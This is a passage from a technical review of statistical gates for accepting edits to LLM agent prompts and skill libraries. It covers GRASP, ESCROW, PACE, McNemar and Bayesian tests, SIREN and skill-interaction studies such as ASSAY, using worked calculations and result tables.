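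The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit ExpeL. The paper describes ExpeL's list as limited to 20 rules, which the method can edit and remove. ExpeL therefore has both features that are supposed to matter, yet it reached only 13.3% on new types with the gate and four proposals. The format of GRASP's skills, the grouping of failures or the variety of its edits could also matter. A direct test would compare full GRASP with the add-only version on new types, but the ablations cover only familiar types.

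The size of GRASP's advantage on new types is also uncertain. There are only two such types, with 30 tasks each, so one rule about a shared convention could raise the score by up to 50 points. With GPT-5.4, accuracy on these tasks went from 1.7% to 80.6%. This is an improvement for anyone using the system, but it doesn't show how well the skills would handle a wide range of new work.

### The cost of the probe

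The agent makes 2.44 model calls per task on average. Each update tests the current library and, on average, 3.68 candidates:

36 tasks × (1 + 3.68) libraries × 2.44 calls ≈ 411 calls

Attempting the batch takes only 117 calls, so most of the calls in training go to the probe. A full run has ten batches and needs about 4,100 probe calls. Methods that update after every task would need far more calls for the same gate. Two of these methods would need 12,065 and 21,060 probe calls per batch.

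GRASP makes 3.7 times as many calls per batch as the simplest memory methods. Its short library later offsets some of that extra computation, because reading it uses fewer tokens on every task. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how often people will use the library and how expensive each test run is.

### Other models and other environments

Moll and colleagues found that GRASP improved all five models they tried on MedAgentBench, by 17 to 48 points. They also moved finished libraries between three of the models without further training. Each cell below gives accuracy on familiar task types, then on new ones.

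| Library written by | Used by gpt-oss-120b | Used by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% / 8.7% | 54.2% / 18.1% | 45.1% / 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% / 56.3% | 79.7% / 36.1% | 72.4% / 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6% / 57.8% | 71.4% / 41.7% | 69.3% / 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% / 77.8% | 76.6% / 71.1% | 85.4% / 80.6% |

Models did better with any borrowed library than with none. On new task types, GPT-5.4's library helped both of the other models more than their own libraries did. On familiar types, however, gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points lower with GPT-5.4's library than with its own. Results for Gemini's library on new types varied by more than 30 points between runs, so they don't support any conclusion.

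Transfer worked much better here than in SkillGen, where 30% of the moves between models lowered accuracy. This is probably because all the models face the same record system with the same strict formats, so a rule about adding a time zone to a date is equally correct for each. Moll and colleagues credit the gate, since libraries that GPT-5.4 wrote with the five rival methods never exceeded 35% on new types. But those methods ran without the gate, so the comparison can't separate the gate's effect from that of the rest of GRASP.

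Skill libraries lowered accuracy when the interface changed. FHIR-AgentBench uses medical records, as MedAgentBench does, but the agent calls its tools differently. Without skills, gpt-oss-120b answered 51.5% of FHIR-AgentBench questions correctly. With libraries from the two versions of MedAgentBench, it answered 47.2% and 45.7% correctly, partly because the skills led it to write malformed calls. A library trained on FHIR-AgentBench raised accuracy to 58.2%.

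Outside medicine, GRASP gained 28.4 points on ALFWorld's household tasks, 20.6 on WebShop's online shopping tasks and 5.0 on database questions. On operating-system tasks it gained 0.9 points, which is less than one task out of 35. Moll and colleagues think the method needs failures that recur and results that a program can check. Open-ended command-line work has fewer repeated mistakes for a rule to fix.

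GRASP had no clear advantage over the best rival methods on the second version of MedAgentBench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 often failed there because they ran out of their eight permitted actions while paging through search results, and none of the methods taught them to avoid this.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same benchmark, GRASP raised accuracy on familiar types from 20.4% to 30.9%, but accuracy on new types fell from 83.6% to 67.0%. The size of that loss is uncertain because it varied a lot between the five runs. Every edit had passed the regression budget, but the probe contained only familiar types, and the budget can't protect tasks that aren't in the probe.

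### What 18 solved tasks can rule out

Even for familiar types, 18 solved tasks are a small sample. Suppose a candidate breaks a share d of all the tasks the model can solve. The chance of seeing no breaks among n randomly chosen solved tasks is (1 − d)ⁿ. The highest break rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 18, d is 15.3%, so a skill that breaks about one solved task in seven could still produce a perfect result on the probe.

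| Solved tasks checked, none broken | Highest plausible break rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A quick approximation is 3/n. For payroll or medical orders, where breaking just 1% of working cases could be unacceptable, about 300 solved tasks are needed.

The bound applies to a single candidate chosen in advance, but GRASP tests up to four. A candidate that breaks 10% of solved tasks has a 15% chance of breaking none of the 18. If four such candidates had independent results, the chance that at least one broke none would be 48%.

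Testing every candidate on 299 solved tasks would take about 3,400 calls per batch. Screening candidates on a small probe, then running only the winner and the current library on the larger set, would take about 1,460.

A rule that no solved task may ever fail is also unworkable on a large set. If the model randomly fails 2% of the tasks it can normally solve, an unchanged library would pass all 18 tasks in a small set 70% of the time, but would almost never pass all 299 in a large one. GRASP allows for such failures by comparing each candidate with a fresh baseline. But a single baseline run is also noisy, and one with unusually many failures raises R₀ and loosens the budget for every candidate in the batch.

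Rerun noise can also let useless edits meet both conditions. Suppose each previously failed task has a 10% chance of passing on any run, each previously passed task has a 10% chance of failing, and the candidate changes nothing. It would meet both conditions about 37% of the time. Without the budget, the figure would be 42%, so the budget does little against noise and is mainly useful against candidates that actually break solved tasks.

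Moll and colleagues argue that their gate operates well above the noise, because accepted edits had a median net gain of three tasks and a mean of four. But in the calculation above, useless candidates that pass the gate have an average net gain of 2.5 tasks, and the best of several would show more. Noise of that size would make many individual acceptances doubtful, although the held-out results show that the accepted edits were useful as a group.

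They also found no benefit from a larger probe. Test accuracy was 82.3% with 16 tasks, 88.8% with 36 and 86.5% with 72. But the largest probe probably never reached its full size, because the training set has 96 tasks and each batch uses 48, leaving only 48 outside the batch. Average accuracy is also a poor way to detect rare breakage, which a larger set of solved tasks would help to find.

### Why a half-and-half probe can mislead

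A balanced probe is efficient because it always includes some tasks that a new prompt or skill could fix and some that it could break. But its net gain estimates the gain in ordinary use only if the model normally solves about half of its tasks.

Suppose the current library solves 90% of tasks. A candidate repairs 5 of 18 failed tasks and breaks 1 of 18 solved ones, a net gain of 4 on the probe, or 11 points. In ordinary use, failures are only a tenth of the work, so the expected change is:

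0.1 × 5/18 − 0.9 × 1/18 ≈ −0.022

The candidate would lower accuracy by about 2 points. At this success rate, breaking one task in the solved half outweighs repairing as many as eight in the failed half. This is the same effect as the changed task mix described earlier, but here the gate itself creates the wrong mix.

GRASP's budget would reject this candidate unless the current library also failed one of the solved tasks. The budget matters more as the library improves, because the net-gain condition becomes more misleading. GRASP went from about 40% to nearly 90% on MedAgentBench, so a single run covered both situations. One could correct the condition simply by measuring the repair and break rates separately and weighting them by how often the model actually fails and succeeds, as in the calculation above.

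The imbalance may partly correct itself as the library improves. GRASP uses up to 18 failed tasks, but a library that solves 85% of 48 tasks leaves only about seven. The probe would then contain more solved tasks than failed ones, which is closer to ordinary use, but it would have very few failed tasks on which to show a repair.

### Protecting fixes through later updates

A budget that compares each candidate with the current library can still let losses build up if each update causes a small loss that the probe misses. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for an agent that audits the financial documents in mortgage applications at the bank BMO. It keeps a growing pool of cases that earlier versions solved. It tests each later update on a sample of the pool and includes some of these cases in the writing model's input as examples of behaviour to preserve.

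They ran this method and a version without the pool through four rounds of updates, each with 210 cases from real use. The pass rate on past cases fell from 0.857 to 0.70 without the pool but stayed near 0.84 with it. On unseen cases, the version with the pool was ahead by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.10. The pool protects the cases it contains, but any benefit for other cases remains unproven.

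The pass rate also misses some damage, because Shu and colleagues count a case as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. A case that used to succeed every time and now succeeds once in three attempts would not count as a regression.

ESCROW also sets a minimum pass rate for each category of case, so that a gain in one category can't hide a loss in another. The minimum is 95% of the pass rate that the skills had at the start of the run. The categories are routine cases, answers unsupported by the documents, and situations the bank's policies don't cover. In one run, these minimums blocked four of nine candidates, all of which looked good on total accuracy and cost.

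Changing the tolerance had little effect on the final result. The pass rate was 0.748 when no drop was allowed, 0.762 with the usual 5% and 0.743 with no floor, and each figure is uncertain by about 0.06. The first two settings may have been the same rule in practice, because these runs used about 13 cases per category and losing a single case meant a drop of more than 7%.

The floors also protect only what worked at the start. The initial skills passed 66% of routine test cases but only 4% and 0% in the other two categories, so those categories had almost nothing to protect. Any progress in them was effectively unprotected until the next run began.

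Other designs limit the harm an edit can do. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an accepted edit changes the skill for only one family of tasks, and the gate requires performance on every earlier family to stay within a set tolerance. *SkillTFM* (2026) rejects an edit if its rate of harm on separate guard tasks is too high.

Stricter gates reject more good edits along with the bad ones, especially when a candidate bundles several changes. *EVISKILL* (2026) examined revisions that a gate had rejected as a whole. GPT-5.5 picked up to three promising edits from each revision, and these edits could raise accuracy above the previous skill's. The gain was on the tasks that had supplied the edits, so it may be smaller on new ones. Testing edits separately or in small groups would let a strict gate keep more of the useful ones, but it would require more test runs.

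## Statistical tests for accepting a change and reporting its gain

Regression budgets do little to stop edits that pass by luck, so other acceptance rules require more evidence than a higher score. These rules reduce false acceptances, but it is less clear that they lead to a better final prompt, because the two main experiments on this question gave conflicting results. No acceptance rule measures how much the final version has improved, so measuring the gain requires a separate set of tasks.

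### The exact McNemar test

The McNemar gate uses a one-sided form of the exact paired test applied earlier to SkillGen's two failed skills. With w repairs and ℓ regressions, it calculates the chance of getting at least w heads in w + ℓ coin flips:

p = Σ C(w + ℓ, k) / 2^(w + ℓ), summed over k from w to w + ℓ

The gate accepts the candidate if p is at most 0.05. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the edit with 15 repairs and 9 regressions has a p-value of 0.15 and fails. The edit with 6 repairs and no regressions has the same gain but a p-value of 0.016, so it passes.

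The smallest result that can pass is five repairs with no regressions, a gain of 31 points on 16 tasks. Real improvements are usually much smaller. In Hu and Tang's fully scored TREC runs with Qwen2.5 models, the models' own first rewrites improved accuracy by about 5 to 7 points on average, or roughly one task in 16.

### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

Another rule is to split the validation set in two. The optimiser picks the best candidate on one half, then accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Because the optimiser did not use the second half to pick that candidate, the winner's curse does not inflate the candidate's score there in that round.

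Splitting the tasks in half makes each comparison noisier. With 16 tasks, only eight are left for the confirmation, and a candidate that repairs 7.5% of tasks and breaks another 7.5% would still beat the incumbent on those eight about 30% of the time. The confirmation also protects less when the loop reuses the same halves, because the incumbent has already won on both.

### A Bayesian threshold

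A fixed 5% test demands the same strength of evidence whether most proposals are good or bad. A Bayesian gate takes the quality of past proposals into account. It starts from the average true effect μ of a proposal and the spread s of those effects, then combines them with the measured gain to estimate the candidate's true gain. It accepts the best candidate if that estimate is positive. When the candidates' measurement errors are independent, this amounts to a threshold:

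accept if measured gain > −μ · e² / s²

Here e is the standard error of the measured gain. Hu and Tang estimated μ and s from pilot runs in which they scored every candidate on a large set. For the 1.5B model on TREC, proposals after the first round had an average effect of −9.4 points with a spread of 7.1. With the variance used earlier (v = 0.15), the formula gives a threshold of about 17 points on 16 tasks and 1 point on 256. A 5% test would require about 16 points on 16 tasks and 4 points on 256.

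In the first round, when the average proposal helped by 5.6 points, the threshold is below zero, so the rule would accept some candidates that scored lower than the incumbent. After an earlier version of the gate failed, Hu and Tang also required the measured gain to be positive. That version estimated s during the run, and its estimate fell to zero after two rounds. Its decisions then no longer depended on the scores, and it accepted candidates that had measured as worse. The gain under that version peaked at 18.4 points and ended at 5.8.

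Running a pilot is a serious burden, and reusing estimates from another model or task makes the gate less useful. When Hu and Tang took the estimates from another model on the same task, the gate still avoided most of the harm of greedy acceptance in single decisions. With estimates from a different task, it did no better than an ordinary McNemar test. Developers without a pilot could set a threshold by replaying the gate with unchanged candidates, as Zhou and colleagues did with BiPA, but that threshold accounts only for chance, not for the quality of the proposals.

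### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

None of these rules accounts for the information a loop gains by reusing the same tasks over many rounds. Two older methods address this by limiting how much each comparison reveals about those tasks.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the previous best by at least that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times, however many entries people submit. Entrants can therefore receive far fewer different sequences of feedback, which reduces the number of hidden comparisons described earlier.

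The Ladder's guarantee suits large test sets. For k candidates and n tasks, it allows an error on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 50 percentage points for 80 candidates and 64 tasks. Blum and Hardt also give a version with no preset step size, in which a new candidate must beat the best so far by more than one standard error of the paired difference. On 16 tasks with v = 0.15, that requires a net gain of at least two tasks.

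The reusable holdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, puts a program between the developer and the holdout data. For each question about a candidate, the program compares the candidate's average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with some noise added and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. In the simulation with coin-flip labels described earlier, this kept the estimated accuracy near the true 50%.

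The added noise is small for a holdout of 10,000 records, but with a few dozen tasks it could hide most real gains. Neither of the two experiments compared below tested the Ladder or the reusable holdout.

### PACE as a betting game

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, lets a developer check the evidence after every task and stop early. It works like a series of bets that the candidate is better:

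1. The game starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same task. If both succeed or both fail, the wealth stays the same.
3. A repair multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a regression multiplies it by 0.5.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, PACE accepts the candidate at once. If the tasks run out first, PACE rejects it.

After w repairs and ℓ regressions, the wealth is 1.5^w × 0.5^ℓ.

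| Repairs | Regressions | Final wealth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | Rejected |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Accepted |
| 10 | 2 | 14.4 | Rejected |
| 11 | 2 | 21.6 | Accepted |
| 15 | 9 | 0.9 | Rejected |

The rejections hold only if the wealth did not reach 20 at any point. A change with ten repairs and two regressions would pass in 14 of the 66 possible orders, for example if the first eight results were all repairs.

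The limit of 20 comes from the 5% error rate. If repairs and regressions are equally likely, each bet multiplies the wealth by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average, and no stopping rule can raise the average wealth above 1. If a useless candidate reached 20 more than one time in 20, the average would exceed 1, so the chance of a false acceptance is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the wealth. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

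With an ordinary McNemar test, someone who recalculated the p-value after every task and stopped at the first value below 0.05 would accept useless candidates more than 5% of the time. PACE allows this kind of early stopping, but it requires eight straight repairs where McNemar requires five.

Another drawback of the fixed bet size is that, in the long run, wealth grows only if repairs make up more than ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%, of the discordant tasks. In the example with 15 repairs and 9 regressions, the share is 62.5%. With ten times as many tasks and the same proportions, the McNemar p-value would be below 0.001, but PACE's final wealth would be only about 0.2. PACE can therefore miss a real gain of 6 points even with 1,000 tasks, if the edit also breaks many of them.

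Bets that adapt to earlier results can avoid this. Hu and Tang tried one such version on TREC with 64 validation tasks, in three exploratory runs per model. It ended 1.8 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 9.5 points below with the 7B model.

### What the 5% guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to one candidate that the developer finalizes before the test, on tasks that did not influence how it was written or chosen. It does not limit false acceptances across a whole run. If a loop tested 80 useless candidates separately, the guarantee would still allow four false acceptances on average.

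Picking the best of four candidates first also weakens the formal guarantee, because the chance of falsely accepting the winner can then be as high as 20% per round. Reusing the tasks in later rounds removes the guarantee for both PACE and McNemar. ZayxShawn states that the bound holds per decision and relies on experiments to show that it helps over a run.

The test also gives repairs and regressions equal weight. A candidate with 30 repairs and 12 regressions passes easily, so a developer who must protect solved tasks still needs a limit on regressions.

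### PACE's tests with a planted improvement

ZayxShawn tested whether PACE keeps good changes and rejects bad ones by putting a harmful instruction into the starting prompt for grade-school maths problems. Removing the instruction gave a large, known gain. A change counted as false if it gave no gain on the 120 fresh problems, and as harmful if it lowered the score. The table shows averages over five runs.

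| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted the planted improvement in every run and nothing else. It needed about 18% fewer validation runs than greedy acceptance because it could stop early. But with the 1.5B model, the two methods' final prompts were equally good. With the 3B model, the 20-point difference between them is uncertain because the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs.

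A paired test with a fixed number of tasks matched PACE on every measure in this table, so early stopping saved runs but did not improve the decisions. The planted gain was also 57 points, a net gain of about 23 of the 40 validation problems, which is so large that even a strict test could hardly miss it.

In a milder version, the planted instruction lowered performance by only about 18 points. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, although 17% of its changes were harmful. PACE made no false changes but recovered only 14 points.

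PACE kept almost no changes in the runs described earlier, where greedy acceptance kept many although no large improvement was available. With each of the two smaller models, PACE accepted only one change across three runs, and both appear to have been false acceptances.

### Hu and Tang's whole runs

Hu and Tang tested three stricter acceptance rules in the pre-registered runs of their self-rewriting loop, where improvements had to come from the writing model itself. They ran each rule eight times in each of four settings, using 16 validation tasks unless stated otherwise. The table shows the average gain on held-out tasks, in points. The last column shows the number of accepted changes across all 32 runs, with the number that lowered held-out accuracy in brackets.

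| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K | Average | Average, 64 tasks | Accepted (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 69 (19) |
| McNemar, 5% | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 3 (0) |
| Choose, then confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 31 (5) |
| Bayesian, with pilot | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 50 (15) |

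No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance overall. On TREC with 16 tasks, the McNemar test lowered the score by 7.4 points with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. On average, the Bayesian gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and the choose-then-confirm rule ended 1.6 points below, a difference that was not significant. These results make a large benefit from stricter rules unlikely, at least in these settings.

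The Bayesian gate did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. It accepted 15 changes there, nearly as many as greedy acceptance did, and nine of the 15 were harmful. Better estimates might have prevented it from accepting some of the harmful changes.

Larger validation sets helped more than stricter acceptance rules. Greedy acceptance with 64 tasks gained 9.3 points on average, more than any rule achieved with 16, though it needed four times as many validation runs.

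The stricter rules did look better when Hu and Tang evaluated each decision separately. In this exploratory analysis, they took the stored results of fully scored runs and drew a new set of tasks for each decision. It is also the only analysis in which they tested PACE in its published form. The table shows the average effect of one decision on held-out accuracy, in points.

| Rule | 16 tasks | 128 tasks |
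|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | 0.50 |
| PACE | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| McNemar, 5% | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Choose, then confirm | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Bayesian, with pilot | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Always the best choice | 1.40 | 1.61 |

With 16 tasks, every stricter rule avoided the average loss from greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting fewer candidates. Greedy acceptance accepted a candidate in 44% of decisions and the Bayesian gate in 8%, but about the same share of their accepted changes were harmful (58% and 59%, respectively). With 128 tasks, greedy acceptance did slightly better than PACE.

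### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each experiment measures success. PACE's main result is a lower rate of false changes, and Hu and Tang's results agree on that measure. With 16 tasks, their McNemar test accepted no harmful changes, while the greedy loops accepted 19. But the test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so most loops kept their poor one-sentence starting prompt.

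A strict test gives up more of the available gain when the individual improvements are small. It easily accepts a planted gain of 57 points, but it rejects most gains of 5 to 7 points on a small set. Even PACE's milder test lost 4 of the 18 available points. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, missing the early improvements hurt performance far more than accepting a few slightly harmful changes later.

Lock-in may also block some of the changes that a stricter rule would reject. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per task and kept the result, and their greedy loops accepted only about two changes per run with 16 tasks. The single-decision analysis used new tasks every time, so it had no lock-in, which could explain why stricter rules helped there but not in whole runs.

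In PACE's runs with random answers, an incumbent could lose its lucky score whenever the loop ran it again. That would weaken lock-in and may explain why greedy acceptance kept so many changes in those runs, compared with only about three in the runs with a planted improvement.

The number of candidates also matters. PACE's loop considered one proposal per round, while Hu and Tang's picked the best of four, which removed some of the worst rewrites before the gate was applied. Choosing the best of several also makes false passes more likely, but with 16 tasks the McNemar test was strict enough that this had little effect.

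The case for a stricter rule is therefore strongest when the current prompt already works, most proposals do harm, and answers vary from run to run. Hu and Tang used only greedy acceptance in their runs from strong starting prompts, so they didn't test whether a stricter rule helps there. When the starting prompt is poor, the evidence better supports greedy acceptance on a larger validation set.

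### Measuring the final gain

A loop's own validation scores are a poor basis for reporting its gain, whichever gate it uses. Hu and Tang compared three ways to estimate the gain of the version a loop reached after 19 rounds. The first takes the gain straight from the validation set. The second uses the loop's own scores to estimate what share of the measured advantage was luck, then shrinks each accepted candidate's advantage by that share. The third is an audit that scores only the seed and the current version on tasks the loop never used.

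The table shows the average bias and the typical error (root mean square), in points, for each size of the loop's validation set. Hu and Tang measured the true gain on 300 further tasks.

| Estimate | 16 tasks: bias / error | 64 tasks: bias / error | 256 tasks: bias / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gain | 10.8 / 15.5 | 6.1 / 9.0 | 1.8 / 4.7 |
| Shrunken gain | 0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
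| Audit on 32 tasks | −0.1 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 8.7 | 0.0 / 9.0 |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 tasks | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

An audit on 64 tasks removed the average bias. It takes 128 runs, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 validation tasks uses to score candidates. But a typical error of about 6 points remained, nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in those loops. An audit of this size can confirm a gain of 20 points but can't distinguish a gain of 3 points from a small loss.

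These errors imply a variance of about 0.17 per task, so a standard error of 2 points would take about 430 audit tasks. The gain measured on 256 validation tasks was closer to the true gain than the gain measured on 64 audit tasks, because it was only slightly biased and less noisy.

Shrinking needs no extra runs, and it also removed most of the average bias. In individual settings with 16 tasks, however, its errors still ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points. It removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. The method uses differences between candidates, so it can't detect luck they all share by descending from the same incumbent.

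### What SIREN assumes and delivers

SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, is a method for reporting results after a search has ended. It needs a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of tasks that the search did not use. It then works like this:

1. SIREN splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. It scores every candidate on the first half and turns the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
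3. It averages the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
4. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.
5. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the tasks 2,000 times. This accounts both for a task's effect on the held-out scores and for its effect on the weights.

The statistical theory assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, that there are many more tasks than shortlisted candidates, and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer violates the last assumption when two candidates are nearly tied, because a single task can then change which one is picked. In a simulation of near ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with the top-scorer rule and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

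The correction matters most when many candidates are about equally good. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave 50 candidates the same true quality and scored them on 500 tasks. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

However, SIREN estimates the average result of choosing a candidate at random according to the weights, which can be far from the score of the winning prompt. The weights are almost equal with the settings used in the main experiments. If one of ten prompts truly scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best prompt gets a weight of about 11%. SIREN's estimate would then be about 31%, although a developer who used only the best prompt would get 40%.

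The main comparison covers 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The winner's ordinary score differed from SIREN's target by 1.85 points on average, while SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. But much of that gap arises because SIREN's target is a weighted average, whereas the ordinary score describes only the winner. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse was small here because there were only six to ten candidates and over 1,000 evaluation tasks.

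SIREN also treats the completed search as fixed, so its interval doesn't include the variation from running the optimiser again. Zhang and colleagues checked this by repeating a search with five sets of development tasks and two random seeds for each. The weighted choice from the original search scored 0.5 points lower than the prompts from the repeated searches, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to 1.9. This interval is too wide to show that SIREN's figure is a good estimate of the average result of a new search.

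## What passing the gate leaves unchecked

A sound test can show that a skill raises one score on one set of tasks. But people then use the skill alongside others, care about effects the score doesn't measure, and keep using it after their tasks or models change. Any of these can undo a gain that was real during the test, and a stricter gate of the same kind would not prevent that.

### Skills tested alone and used together

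*Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) describes a gate that tests each skill by itself. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 5 in the main runs, analyzes a weaker model's failures at tasks such as renaming files or restocking an inventory, then writes skills to prevent them. The weaker model attempts one to four development tasks from the same category, once with only the new skill and once with no skills. The skill is added to the library if it raises the number of solved tasks. The system also runs up to two tasks from other categories to check for interference, but it only logs the result, so a skill that breaks those tasks can still be added.

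Eight of the 12 skills whose full text Liu and Wu analysed passed the gate because of a single task. If the weaker model solved such a task half the time, a useless skill would pass one time in four. Chance passes were probably rarer, because the test runs used a temperature of 0. In a control experiment, Liu and Wu gave the strong model a false description of the weaker one, and none of the strong model's 48 candidates passed.

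With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the weaker model, the finished libraries raised success on held-out tasks from 75.0% without skills to an average of 86.5% over four runs. In those runs, the software supplied at most two skills per task, chosen by the task's category label. Supplying a whole library also helped DeepSeek but lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 14.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 27.5). Qwen gained 8.3 points when it chose up to two skills itself.

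Conflicts between skills may have caused that loss, or the amount of text may have confused a small model. Every library also starts with generic skills that never went through the gate, and some of those may have done the harm.

*SkillFusion* (2026) reports a more controlled test on 164 programming tasks. With one skill, the agent solved 82.3% of them. Success fell to 71.6% when skills gave contradictory instructions, to 77.6% when they expressed competing preferences, to 75.8% when they repeated each other, and to 63.1% with all three problems at once. The experiment introduced these problems deliberately, so it measures how much they can lower success but not how often they occur in real libraries.

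Overlapping skills are common, though. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out which skills the coding agent Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills does the same job as another skill installed alongside it.

Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, tested what happens when a model has two such skills in its context. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, each pair for a single job such as writing commit messages, and gave each skill six rules that a program can check. Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was alone, but only 61% to 62% when the other skill in the pair was also present. Adding a skill for a different job did not change how many rules the models followed.

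Contradictions explain little of this drop, because only one rule in each skill directly contradicts the other skill. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed every rule unique to one skill and ignored every rule unique to the other. This happened mainly because the models copied the format of the worked example in each skill. When both skill files ended with an example that followed both skills, the all-or-nothing pattern fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs.

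Telling the models which skill had priority did not get them to follow the rules they had ignored. With a single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the rules that are compatible with each other. Merging skills that do the same job and testing the merged file is therefore better than testing each skill alone, since each would have passed on its own.

Skills for different jobs can also fail when one task needs both. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) argues that a model that succeeds at each of two operations may still fail when a task needs them in sequence. Its experiments tested skills trained into a model's weights, so whether written skills fail in the same way still needs testing.

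### Hiding skills at random

A library may hold a hundred skills, far too many to test every combination. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, propose a cheaper method called ASSAY, which estimates what each skill contributes while others are present:

1. ASSAY hides a random part of the library, keeping each skill with a probability of 40%, and the agent attempts 15 development tasks. It repeats this with 12 random selections, for a total of 180 runs.
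2. For every skill and task, it subtracts the success rate in runs without the skill from the success rate in runs with it.
3. It splits skills whose effect varies widely into two versions with different conditions, removes skills with little effect, and merges near-duplicates. A split stays only if the library still solves at least as many of the 15 tasks.
4. For each new task, it finds the eight most similar development tasks and averages each skill's effects on them, giving more weight to closer matches. It hides any skill with a predicted effect below −0.10. If too few skills would remain, the agent gets the whole library.

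The third step can narrow a rule that is too broad. One skill had a rule to go through every page of results, which helps when comparing products but wastes steps when the agent already knows which item to buy. ASSAY split it into one rule for browsing and another for buying a specific item.

The fourth step is for skills that are useful elsewhere in the library. In Wang and colleagues' main example, an agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit a 6.3-by-6.3-inch space, from a seller rated at least 4.5. Without skills, it failed because it did not enforce the size limit. It also failed with the full library. It succeeded after ASSAY hid two skills, one about checking Spotify playback and the other about checking the results of actions.

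This is only one task, and the evidence against the Spotify skill is weak. Its average effect on the development tasks was −0.067, less than one standard error from zero at the noise level Wang and colleagues assume. The results over whole test sets are more convincing. The main benchmark, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps for shopping, email and payments. The table shows success rates for the two models for which Wang and colleagues also report results with the original library.

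| Model and test set | No skills | Original library | ASSAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, normal (168 tasks) | 61.9% | 67.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.1, harder (417 tasks) | 52.5% | 49.9% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, normal | 69.1% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, harder | 47.0% | 63.1% | 69.3% |

All seven models in the study scored 4.3 to 22.6 points higher with ASSAY than without skills on both test sets. On τ-bench's retail tasks, five models gained between 2 and 9 points, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing.

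Part of the gain comes from five hand-written templates that Wang and colleagues added and ASSAY never hides, rather than from measuring skills. For GPT-5.1 on the normal tasks, the templates added 6.0 points, reorganising the library added 2.0, and hiding skills for each task added 7.5. Hiding the skills with the best predicted effects instead of the worst lowered the score by 4.7 points. This suggests that the predictions are informative and that the agent did not benefit merely from having less to read.

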